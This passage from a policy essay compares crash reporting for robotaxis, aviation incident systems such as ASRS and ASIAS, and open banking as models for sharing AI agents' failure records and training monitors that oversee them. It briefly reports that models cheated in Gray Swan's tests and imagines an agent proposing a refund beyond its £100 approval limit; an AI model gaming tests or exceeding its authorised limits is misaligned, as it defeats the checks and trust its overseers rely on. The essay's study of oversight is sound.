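| System failures | Not required | Each time a test driver takes over because of one |
| Stranded cars | Not required | Each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it |
| Miles driven | Not required | Required |

The braking rule comes closest to a duty to report near misses. It applies when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) in a sharp stop on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must say where the stop happened and what kind of object seemed to trigger it. The rule does not cover commercial services such as Waymo's, although Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

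California used to require a report on every disengagement, which meant any time a test car's automated system failed or the driver took over for safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included many precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Claude Code's records have a similar problem, because most interruptions are routine. But the narrower rule that replaced California's old one could miss a driver who takes over because a car that is working properly has misjudged a cyclist. Many of the most useful refusals of an agent's actions would be similar, because the software runs as designed but chooses the wrong action.

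### One crash report

A July 2025 crash in Austin, Texas, shows how much a public report contains. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, a Tesla robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and would not move on. The car's safety monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control. The operator drove left, over the kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury.

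| In the public report | What an engineer would still need |
|---|---|
| The car had stopped and would not continue | What the software detected and why it waited |
| A remote operator took over | What the operator could see and how far the video lagged |
| The car crossed a kerb and hit a fence at 8 mph | The operator's commands, the car's response and whether automatic braking was on |
| The month, city, model, damage and injury | Whether earlier takeovers had nearly ended the same way |
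| Nothing about repairs to the system | What Tesla changed afterwards |

A rival could still learn from the left-hand column alone. It could test whether its own remote operators can drive a car into a fence, then limit their speed or keep automatic braking on while they drive.

Tesla presumably had most of the information in the right-hand column, but in January 2026 a remote operator drove another stuck Tesla into a construction barricade at 9 mph. The two crashes may have had different causes, but having the full record of the first did not prevent the second. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had filed four more crash reports by July, one of them classified as a remote operator collision.

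Short reports can also lead to repairs without giving rivals any data. NHTSA can demand further details when it investigates, so the first report needs only enough information to raise suspicion. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, another robotaxi company, after identifying 16 crashes. In August, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles because the cars could change lanes without giving way, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The recall fixed Avride's cars and told other companies about the fault, but not necessarily its cause.

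Crash investigations depend on honest answers from companies. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, then a leading robotaxi company, and the car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California's DMV revoked Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging began.

### What companies keep secret and publish

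Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The written account is usually the most useful to other engineers. Electrek reports that Tesla withheld all of its written accounts for nearly a year, while Waymo, Zoox and every other operator of self-driving cars published theirs. Tesla released all 17 of its accounts in May 2026.

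Tesla had argued that competitors could use the information to judge its progress. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter to NHTSA about further records on eight crashes, Tesla said disclosure would reveal details of its software, the data its cars capture and how it investigates crashes. The people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed had described much the same fears, although a company that wants confidentiality has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

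The 17 accounts contain little that would help a rival copy Tesla's software. In seven of them, another road user hit the Tesla while it was stationary or creeping forward. The accounts do expose some weak points, since Teslas also hit a chain, a trailer hitch and an electrical pole. But keeping them secret may have hurt Tesla's reputation more than releasing them would have. In February, Fortune (2026) had only crash totals, and it reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, an average human driver would have had about four. Nobody outside the company and NHTSA could tell how many of the 14 were the fault of other drivers.

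The companies that published their accounts from the start could have requested confidentiality under the rules. They may have published partly for the sake of their reputations. Several people whom Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed said they would be more willing to share data with universities, which could improve their company's standing without exposing much to competitors.

The same motive can also make voluntary data less useful. Tesla publishes a safety report with average crash rates, which may reassure customers but would not help an engineer prevent any particular crash. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's data had serious statistical problems.

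Sandhaus and colleagues cite Volvo's free sharing of its seat belt patent as a precedent for openness. But a patent already describes the invention publicly, so Volvo gave up its exclusive rights without revealing a secret.

### Sharing the scenario without the system

Sandhaus and colleagues' most promising proposal is to separate data about a dangerous situation from data about the system that encountered it. A scenario describes the car's surroundings, such as the road layout, the weather and the movements of other road users. System data include the company's sensor recordings, labels, software and model outputs. Companies would add scenarios to a shared virtual platform, where each could test its own software without seeing anyone else's.

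One of Tesla's accounts describes a dog that ran into a junction from the right as the car approached a green light at 27 mph. Without Tesla's camera images, a rival could still recreate this scene in a simulator, vary the dog's speed and see whether its own car stops in time.

This would protect the design of a company's models and sensors, but not everything the interviewees wanted to keep private. If a company submits ten scenarios with dogs, its rivals will suspect that its cars have trouble with dogs. A platform could hide contributors' names and include situations that cars handled well, but with only a few companies in each city, rivals might still guess who submitted a scenario.

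Scenarios also help little when the cause of a crash is inside the system. In October 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's briefing, a tiny rounding discrepancy could make a diagnostic check wrongly detect a mismatch in the car's location. The automated system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Another company could simulate that road many times without finding the fault. With a one-sentence explanation of the cause, its engineers would know where to look in their own code, and Pony.ai would not have to share its code.

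Someone would also have to find each event and turn it into a scenario. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest incentive programmes to offset such costs, and a sharing law could make recipients pay part of them.

One interviewee preferred federated learning, in which each company trains a common model on its own data and shares only the improved model, not its records. This might suit AI monitors, but the companies would first have to agree on a common model and record format. Sandhaus and colleagues also suggest a shared set of safety tests. Companies have a reason to help design the tests others will use to judge them, though they may favour tests that their own cars pass. The study did not try out any of these proposals.

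### Scenarios for AI agents

The refund scenario would include the complaint, the agent's tools, the order system's reply, the £100 approval limit and the correct refund. The model, the developer's instructions and the agent's reasoning would stay private. Another company could build a mock shop with the same tools and check whether its own agent proposes £480. It should repeat the test many times, because an agent can behave differently on each run. An agent that makes the mistake 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰).

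The scenario must preserve the detail that caused the mistake. Suppose the order system gave the price as "48.0" and the agent missed the decimal point. A summary with only the phrase "misread the amount" would omit this detail, and another agent might pass a test that used "£48" but still fail in a real shop.

A mock shop would be much easier to build than a realistic street, because an order system mostly exchanges text. But an agent, unlike a car on a public street, often works among a customer's private files, so someone may have to build a substitute project that reproduces the problem.

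Some failures will come from the system itself, as with Pony.ai's car. An agent might forget the £100 limit because its software deletes old messages to save space. The same complaint would not cause this mistake in an agent that keeps its whole history, but with a short explanation, other developers would know to check how their own agents handle old messages. A useful report would therefore describe the scenario and, if known, the cause.

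## Aviation incident reporting and pooled flight data

Airlines once kept near misses to themselves too. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to pass the information to other airlines, as NASA (2021) recounts. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. One clear warning might have saved them, and United could have given it without sharing a large collection of data.

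The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. The programme received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union insisted that the FAA not receive the reports and proposed that NASA, the space agency, collect them instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with FAA funding.

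### Compulsory and voluntary systems

People who recommend "aviation incident reporting" as a model for AI could mean any of several systems, only some of which are compulsory. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must investigate every civil aviation accident and serious incident in the United States, as its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). Air traffic controllers must also report certain events, such as two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow.

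Most other reports are voluntary. Many airline employees can report to their own company's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) as well as to ASRS. A committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviews each ASAP report. Nobody may discipline an employee on the basis of an accepted report, but the committee can reject reports that involve gross negligence, crime, alcohol or deliberate falsehood.

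Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data from an aircraft's recorders, so it does not depend on a pilot noticing a problem. FAA (2022) lists both ASAP and FOQA among its voluntary programmes. Airlines have been careful about who holds the recordings. The Flight Safety Foundation describes quarterly briefings in which airlines showed the FAA trends and planned corrections without handing over the data.

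Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools all these records. It began in 2007 with seven airlines. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The FAA pays for ASIAS, but the airlines' data go to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. NBAA (2017), a business aviation association, called MITRE a trusted third party that reassures operators worried about privacy. MITRE removes identifying details, adds radar and weather records, and gives members trends and comparisons.

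| System | Who supplies the information | Compulsory? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | NTSB investigators, with evidence from those involved | Yes | The public, in a final report |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Air traffic controllers | Yes, for listed events | The FAA and ASIAS; the NTSB on request |
| ASRS | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others | No | The public, without names |
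| ASAP | Airline staff | No | The airline, its review committee and ASIAS |
| FOQA | Aircraft recorders | No | The airline and ASIAS |
| ASIAS | Airlines and other members, plus FAA data | No | Members, as combined figures |

ASIAS has recorder data from more than 32 million flights, so it can reveal very rare problems. A fault that appears once in ten million flights would turn up about three times.

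ASIAS lets an airline compare its own performance with the average, but not see another airline's data. Even accident investigators have limited access. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask only about specific airline accidents, and the ASIAS board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from the answer. A small company could learn from a similar pool for AI agents about failures it had never seen, but it would not get the trajectories it needed to train its own monitor.

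### How one report becomes a warning

In April 2024, an airliner was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when its collision-avoidance system sounded an alert. The display showed a helicopter about 300 feet below. The captain never saw it, and air traffic control had not mentioned it. The crew adjusted their descent, landed normally and sent a report to ASRS, in which they suggested keeping airliners farther from the helicopters that flew along the river.

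A pilot who has broken a rule gains some protection by reporting. As NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains, the FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification;
- the FAA has not found another violation by the same person in the past five years;
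- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The airline crew probably had little to fear, but a helicopter pilot who had strayed above the altitude limit would have had more reason to want the protection.

Two NASA analysts read each report within five working days. If they find a hazard, they can send a warning, without the reporter's details, to an organisation with the authority to fix it. Some reports get a fuller analysis, in which an analyst combines reports of the same event and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and address as proof of reporting, and destroys the original. The rest of the report goes into a public database. After that, nobody can trace the reporter, even to ask further questions.

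Removing names and exact dates works well for a pilot's account, which still makes sense without them. Short accounts by the people who supervise AI agents could be similarly easy to share, unlike the agents' full logs.

Many of the warnings concern small problems with quick fixes. In 2023, NASA told the FAA about a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting. The FAA found that two charts showed different directions for the loop and arranged to correct them. After another warning, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a piece of pavement for a usable route.

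By the end of 2023, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 warnings, or one for every 278 reports. From 2014 to 2023, the rate was closer to one in 600. A reporting system for AI agents would therefore need enough skilled readers to find the few reports that matter. NASA runs ASRS but cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so a system for AI agents would also need somebody to act on those reports.

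The April 2024 report reached the public database. Nine months later, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided beside the same airport. Investigators then searched the database and found 33 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters at the airport. The April 2024 report was the most recent of them.

### Whether sharing made flying safer

Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American airline had a crash that killed large numbers of passengers. Supporters of data sharing often credit this record to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint effort by government and industry. CAST began in 1997, after two crashes the previous year had killed 340 people, and aimed to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80%. According to ASIAS, CAST reported in 2007 that the rate had fallen by 83%.

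The pool could not have caused that decline, because pooling began only in the autumn of 2007, when CAST announced the result. CAST did not adopt a safety measure based entirely on pooled data, rather than prompted by an accident or incident, until 2014. ASRS is a more plausible contributor, but it had already been running for two decades when CAST began.

Airlines also bought more reliable aircraft with better terrain warnings and collision-avoidance systems, and they improved their training, while air traffic control improved too. These changes would have prevented some accidents even if nobody had shared a report. But they were not entirely separate from reporting, since engineers and instructors learn from earlier failures. The starting point may also have exaggerated the progress, because a target set after an unusually bad year is easier to meet.

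Crashes are now so rare that even a large improvement in safety is hard to detect. An industry that expects ten fatal crashes in a decade would have five or fewer about one time in 15 by luck alone, even if nothing improved. Any one airline has far fewer crashes to study. An older FAA study, *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, reported that accident and incident rates had fallen markedly across the industry, but that such statistics revealed little about differences between airlines. Another part of it, *safety data*, found little or no statistical evidence that an airline's incidents predicted its future accidents. Incident reports can still be useful despite this finding. An airline with many reports may have staff who are more willing to report, and a report that leads to a repair may prevent the accident it would have predicted.

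No study appears to have isolated whether joining a data pool reduces accidents. The closest is *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), which measured how airlines learn. It found that airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. Near misses led to changes only when they showed obvious signs of major risk, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). These findings support sharing news of accidents, but they give weaker support for sharing near misses, because an airline that receives a report of one can treat the harmless outcome as proof that its safeguards worked.

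Researchers could compare airlines that joined ASIAS early with those that joined later, counting dangerous landings instead of crashes. But fixes based on one airline's data often also protect airlines outside the pool, so this comparison would understate the benefit of sharing.

At Denver's airport, for example, aircraft approaching two parallel runways kept setting off collision alerts. ASIAS supplied analysis to a team from the FAA and industry, and in 2022, after about a decade of work, the airport gained a new approach to one runway, angled three degrees away from the other. Every aircraft that uses the new approach benefits, whoever owns it. ASIAS's own history traces several other changes to pooled data, including a warning that crews at San Francisco had planned take-offs using figures for the wrong runway. These cases are good evidence that shared data can reveal a hazard and lead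 to a specific fix, but weaker evidence about how many accidents the pool has prevented, especially as ASIAS chose the examples.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit a regional jet that was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. PSA Airlines, which was flying the jet for American Airlines, belonged to ASIAS, but the Army did not.

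The NTSB found warnings in almost every system it searched.

| Source | Period | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar records analysed by ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214, of which 85 were especially close |
| Pilots' ASAP reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
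| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
| ASRS reports | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The 15,214 radar encounters were those in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile (1.85 km) of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In the 85 closest, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. (The 85 pilot reports are a separate count.) The 15,214 made up 1.6% of commercial take-offs and landings in that period. Many may have been legal, because controllers could let a pilot who had seen the other aircraft take responsibility for avoiding it. Such encounters became routine, which made dangerous ones harder to recognise.

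One reason nobody acted is that the pool used a poor measure of the danger, the instructions to climb or descend that an airliner's collision-avoidance system gives its pilots. To avoid false alarms, the system does not give these instructions below 900 feet during descent, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges, but its data could not show the same problem closer to the runway. By this measure, Reagan National was safer than the national average and ranked 114th of 257 airports, so an analyst looking for the most dangerous airport would have started elsewhere.

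The FAA had better information but did not use it well. Its automated system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers, who mainly checked for rule violations, classified none as near collisions. Other radar records showed that 49% of helicopter flights on the stretch of route where the collision happened had exceeded the altitude limit at least once, which the FAA had not been tracking. ASIAS could have used the radar data on close encounters but did not actively monitor those encounters, and PSA had no access to the data.

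Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off alerts in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data and did not routinely use the information that the FAA published. A short message after each alert might have been more useful to the Army than joining a large data pool.

Controllers in the airport's tower already knew the route was dangerous. The Air Current reports that an airliner aborted its landing on 24 May 2013 to avoid a helicopter at the same spot. In response, controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the route and asked the FAA to mark the dangerous areas on pilots' charts. The FAA refused to mark them because its rules reserved the term "hotspots" for places on the ground. The danger was also evident from the route's design,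 since a helicopter at the permitted 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner descending normally towards runway 33.

The NTSB concluded that limited access to the data and limited use of them both made the risk harder to identify. Wider sharing would have helped PSA and the Army, but it would probably have made less difference to the FAA, which already had most of the information and had heard the controllers' proposals.

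The warnings were less clear before the collision than they look in hindsight. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that investigators received conflicting estimates even though they knew which airport and which kind of encounter to search for. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so it could not easily compare one airport with another. The NTSB recommended that the FAA create a definition, use it to publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in events such as near collisions.

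Those were two of the NTSB's 50 recommendations, which it cannot force anyone to adopt. The Senate and the House passed different bills in response, the second in April 2026. They had not agreed on a single law when Aero Corner published *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI agents

Airlines fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so a problem that one crew encounters will often affect others. The nearest equivalent among AI agents is companies that rent the same model. A retailer and a bank could both learn from a flaw in that model, even if they give it different tools. Lessons may carry over less well between models, and models change much faster than aircraft. PSA waited three to six months for its data to appear in ASIAS, but that delay matters little for an aircraft that flies for decades. In Gray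 Swan's tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Opus 5. A pool of AI data with a similar delay might mostly describe failures that newer models no longer had.

A crash can make people afraid to fly with any airline, so every airline has some reason to help its rivals avoid one. AI companies share this interest only in part. A disaster could bring strict rules for all of them, but when an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can move to a competitor. A notorious crash by one self-driving company also hurts the others, yet staff at these companies told Sandhaus and colleagues that safety knowledge was a competitive asset.

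A neutral host would be easier to arrange. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator. They argue that people trust NASA with their reports partly because it does not regulate airlines. A government institute with technical staff and no power to issue fines could run a similar system for AI. But having a trusted host did not prevent the collision near Washington. An AI host would also need an agreement requiring developers or a regulator to answer its warnings, even if only to explain why they will not act.

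Protection from punishment would have to work differently for AI agents than it does under ASRS, which mainly protects individuals who might otherwise be fined or lose their licence. The clerk who refused the £480 refund has no such licence and did nothing wrong. With AI agents, the party with most to lose is usually a company, which may fear lawsuits, bad publicity and helping its rivals. The FAA's promise covers only its own penalties, so a safe harbour for AI companies would have to limit how courts and regulators could use a report. It could still exclude deliberate violations and actual accidents, as the FAA does.

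Voluntary reports also depend on a trained person being there to notice the problem. Even pilots miss or ignore many close calls. Radar showed about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet on two helicopter routes near Reagan National, while pilots filed about 18 ASAP reports a year involving helicopters. An AI agent may work with nobody watching, so a pool for agents would have to rely more on automatic records, as FOQA does. The companies would have to choose what to measure, and a poor choice could hide the danger, as it did near the runway.

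### Voluntary pools and the case for a mandate

Aviation is a weaker precedent for compulsory sharing than it first appears, because its richest pools of safety data are voluntary. Near Reagan National, voluntary Aviation Safety Action Program reports described more than twice as many helicopter close calls per year as controllers' mandatory reports. The comparison is imperfect because pilots and controllers see different things, but the mandatory system was clearly not the more complete of the two.

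Several requirements also went unmet. The Defense Department required the Army to monitor flight data from its aircraft, but an Army official told investigators that the programme had no funding. FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence of these reviews at the airport. Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. One specialist, who would speak to investigators only after she retired, described events that controllers should have reported but did not.

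Wei and Heim explain that a mandate can discourage reporting because people report more freely when the aim is to learn than when a report could lead to a fine. Few systems therefore manage to combine learning and enforcement. A longer version of the paper lists at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different groups of employees. AI might similarly need separate channels for model developers, the software companies that build agents and the customers who use them, because each sees a different part of a failure.

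A voluntary pool has gaps wherever an important operator stays out. No airline could have supplied the Army's missing flight data. California and the EU have adopted rules that require reporting of some serious AI incidents, and such rules could cover companies that would never volunteer.

Aviation's voluntary programmes also depend on compulsory rules. Airlines must run a formal safety management system, and if they discover a hazard through it, they must notify the parties who could reduce the risk. Pilots have a reason to report to ASRS because the FAA could otherwise fine them or suspend their licences. Few such rules apply to AI agents or the people who run them, so a government that copied only aviation's voluntary programmes would have few penalties to waive in exchange for reports.

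## Open banking and the customer's right to move data

Under open banking, a bank must let its customers share their account data with other companies of their choice, such as a lender or a budgeting app. Governments introduced this right mainly to increase competition. The data move only when a customer asks, whereas Google's rivals will receive search data without asking the people who searched, and airlines decide whether to join a data pool. A business that uses AI agents could have a similar right over its own agents' records.

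### One loan application

Suppose a woman wants to borrow £5,000. Her bank can see her salary, her rent and whether she runs out of money before payday, but a small online lender has only her application and a credit report. In the UK, she can show the lender her transactions in a few minutes.

1. The lender asks for permission to read the past 12 months of transactions.
2. It sends her to her own bank's app, where she logs in and confirms. The lender never sees her password.
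3. The bank gives the lender a digital key that works only for the data she chose.
4. The lender's software uses the key to request the transactions through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data.
5. The lender decides whether to make an offer. She can withdraw her permission at any time.

The older method is screen scraping, in which a customer gives a company her banking password and its software logs in as her. The method is still common at smaller American banks, according to PCBB's *The Open Banking Rule Is on Pause, Not the Markets* (2026), a newsletter for community banks.

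Britain's financial regulator must first approve the lender, and the bank's system checks the lender's credentials, so the bank does not have to judge whether the lender is trustworthy. The customer's permission also expires, so a company that keeps reading an account in the UK must ask the customer to reconfirm it every 90 days.

A common technical standard keeps down the cost of connecting to banks. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the UK standard, counts 145 outside companies with live services. If each company had to build a different connection to each of the nine largest banks, they would need 1,305 connections in total.

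### The rules in three places

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Competition authority's order of 2017 | Payment services directive of 2015 | Rule of 2024 under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act |
| Who must share | The nine largest banks | All providers of online payment accounts | Most banks and card issuers, but not the smallest banks |
| Technical standard | One, which the nine banks pay for | Common security rules but several interfaces | Standards from recognised industry bodies |
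| Fees for basic access | Banned | Banned | Banned on paper |
| Position in late 2026 | In operation, with permanent rules planned | In force, with a replacement agreed | Enforcement blocked, with a rewrite under way |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2016 that the large, established banks did not have to compete hard for customers. Only about 3% of personal customers changed banks each year. The authority's order led to the launch of open banking in January 2018, according to TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make the scheme permanent and create similar ones in other industries.

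The EU's 2015 directive also gave approved companies free access to accounts with the customer's consent, and banks could not require a contract first. But it set no single interface standard, so a company working across Europe had to support several. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement in November 2025, but the 2015 directive still governs access because the replacement has a long transition period.

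In the United States, section 1033 gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued detailed rules to implement this right in October 2024. The rules limited a company's access to one year unless the consumer renewed permission, and barred banks from charging for access. A federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rules, finding that they were probably arbitrary and beyond its powers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that the injunction binds only the CFPB, so state officials might still try to enforce the rules. Bills in New York would also ban fees and extend the right to small businesses.

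The CFPB sent a replacement to the White House for review in August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The text was not yet public, but earlier reports suggested that banks would be able to charge after a certain number of free requests. In *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, Berry (2026) reported that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies (fintechs) to sue, depending on the fees.

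### Who pays for access

In July 2025, before the new rule was in place, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told data aggregators, the companies that connect apps to banks, that it would start charging them. It had received 1.89 billion requests for data in one month, and customers had directly triggered only 13% of them. The other 1.6 billion or more were requests such as an app refreshing a balance while nobody was looking at it. PCBB reports that the proposed fees could have cost one aggregator, Plaid, up to $300 million a year.

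By November, JPMorgan had agreed deals under which Plaid and three other aggregators pay for access to data, as Reuters' *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025) confirmed. The four account for more than 95% of outside requests for the bank's data. A secure interface costs money to run, and a fee for each request would discourage unnecessary ones, but a bank that sets its own fee can also use it to weaken competing apps.

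Permission to read an account does not necessarily include permission to move money out of it. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the bank would not let outside AI agents move money or pay bills from customers' accounts.

### Did competition increase?

British customers have used their right. The share of consumers and businesses using open banking rose from one in 17 in March 2021 to one in five in March 2025, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Impact Report*. In November 2025, there were 16.56 million connected users and 32.93 million payments (Open Banking Limited, 2026). The user figure counts connections, so a person who uses the service through two bank brands is counted twice, and it covers only the nine banks' brands.

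Adoption figures show that the system works, but not that banks compete harder, because someone who links her account to a budgeting app may still stay with the same bank for life. The consultancy EY estimated the total benefit to the UK economy so far at £8.3 billion, but Open Banking Limited commissioned the estimate and has an interest in a high figure.

The broadest study of competition, *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Buchak and Gornall, 2021), compares countries using hand-collected data on government policies. It covered 168 countries, of which 49 had adopted open banking and 31 were discussing it, according to Columbia Business School's *Open banking empowers bank customers*. The researchers also scored how comprehensive each country's policy was. In their 2022 version, venture capital investment in fintechs rose by 50% after adoption, and by more where the policy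 was more comprehensive.

A country that had attracted $100 million a year would therefore attract about $150 million. That is a large effect, but governments do not adopt open banking at random. A later version of the paper by a larger team, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), found that countries with greater consumer trust in fintechs were more likely to adopt it, and investors might have favoured those countries anyway. Investment is also only an early sign of competition, since a start-up can raise money without lowering customers' interest rates.

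The later version adds more direct evidence of the effects on customers. In Britain, open banking helped consumers get financial advice and credit, and helped small businesses start borrowing from fintechs.

### How access can leave borrowers worse off

*Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that borrowers can lose from data sharing even when each controls their own data. In the model, a bank and a fintech compete to lend to the same people, and each separately tests every applicant. Reliable borrowers always pass, but so do some who will never repay. The bank starts with better data and the fintech with better software.

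Neither lender sees the other's result, so a lender that wins a customer has to worry that the other turned that customer down. This worry is greater for the lender with the weaker test. In equilibrium the weaker lender only breaks even, and the stronger one earns a profit from the bad loans it avoids:

profit per £1 of loan applications = *u* × (*s* − *w*)

Here *u* is the share of applicants who will never repay, *s* is the share of those applicants that the stronger lender detects, and *w* is the share that the weaker lender detects. Profit depends on the gap between *s* and *w*, so competition is most intense when the lenders are equally good at detecting them.

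Suppose that 10% of applicants will never repay, that borrowers will accept rates of up to 30%, and that money costs the lenders nothing.

| | Both lenders detect 50% | With shared data, the fintech detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger lender's profit per £1 of applications | 0p | 4p |
| Bad loans per 1,000 applicants | About 72 | About 47 |
| Average rate for a reliable borrower | About 8.0% | About 9.7% |

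Sharing the data prevents a third of the bad loans, but reliable borrowers pay more. The bank now fears that anyone who accepts its offer has failed the fintech's better test, so it competes less aggressively and the fintech can charge more. If the fintech had started far behind the bank at screening borrowers, the same law could have closed the gap and made loans cheaper.

Asking for consent does not solve the problem, because lenders can draw conclusions from a refusal. A borrower who keeps her transactions private for ordinary reasons appears to be hiding something, so lenders charge her more. If she shares her data to avoid the higher charge, she may still pay more than she did before sharing was possible. Under some conditions, data sharing makes every borrower worse off and benefits lenders.

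Real borrowers do not always behave this way. *Open banking and customer data sharing* (Nam, 2022) studied applications to a large German online lender and found that riskier applicants shared their data more readily. Sharing made approval more likely and reduced the interest rate. If risky borrowers are keen to share, a refusal is a weaker sign that a borrower is risky. But data from one lender cannot show what everyone would have paid if nobody could share. Babina and colleagues' model in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* gives mixed results. Sharing data for financial advice benefits customers generally, but in lending, higher prices for borrowers who are expensive to serve or privacy-conscious offset part of the gain.

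### Portable logs for AI agents

With a similar right, the retailer whose agent proposed a £480 refund could tell its software company to send the agent's trajectories and the clerks' decisions to a new provider in a common format. A regulator or an independent body would approve the companies that could receive the data, since the logs contain shoppers' details. The software company would keep its model, its instructions to the agent and its monitor.

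The new provider could then test its agent on the retailer's past refunds before the agent handles any money. Before auto mode, Claude Code's users were refusing 7% of requests. If clerks reviewed 2,000 refunds a year and refused them at the same rate, a year's export would include 140 refusals. Most would be for routine mistakes, but they would show the retailer's own rules and some of the ways an agent breaks them.

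This would weaken part of the data moat. A retailer that switched providers could take the records from which its old monitor had learned its rules, so the old provider would lose one of the advantages that Radsch described. Rivals, which otherwise cannot get any real records, could get them from willing customers. Records would still pile up at the companies with the most customers, but those companies would no longer control every copy.

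The right to move data would do little to help new providers learn about rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks and each retailer's agent handles 10,000 tasks a year, a new provider would need about 30 customers, each bringing a year of logs, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An established provider with thousands of customers would still have far more data on such failures. Portability also doesn't settle whether one agent's failures help make another agent safer, or whether artificial records would work as well.

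Privacy rules modelled on open banking could prevent even those 30 customers' records from being combined. The New York bills would let a company use a customer's data only as reasonably necessary to provide the service the customer requested. Under such a rule, the new provider could use the retailer's logs to supervise the retailer's agent, but perhaps not to train a monitor for everyone else. The retailer could give separate permission for that, but companies with embarrassing failures would have the most reason to refuse.

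The warning from He, Huang and Zhou could apply here too. An insurer might ask to see an agent's logs before covering a business, and treat a refusal as a bad sign. The right to move data could also help the largest AI developers increase their lead, because they could use it to collect records from their smaller rivals' customers.

The retailer could instead keep the same agent and send its logs to an independent monitor. The monitor would not depend on the agent's supplier, and it might notice mistakes that the supplier did not want to publicise. But a nightly export would reveal a wrong £480 payment only the next morning. To stop the payment, the monitor would need to see it as soon as the agent proposed it and be able to block it. A supplier could object much more strongly to giving the monitor that access, as JPMorgan did to agents that move money.

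### What the EU Data Act already provides

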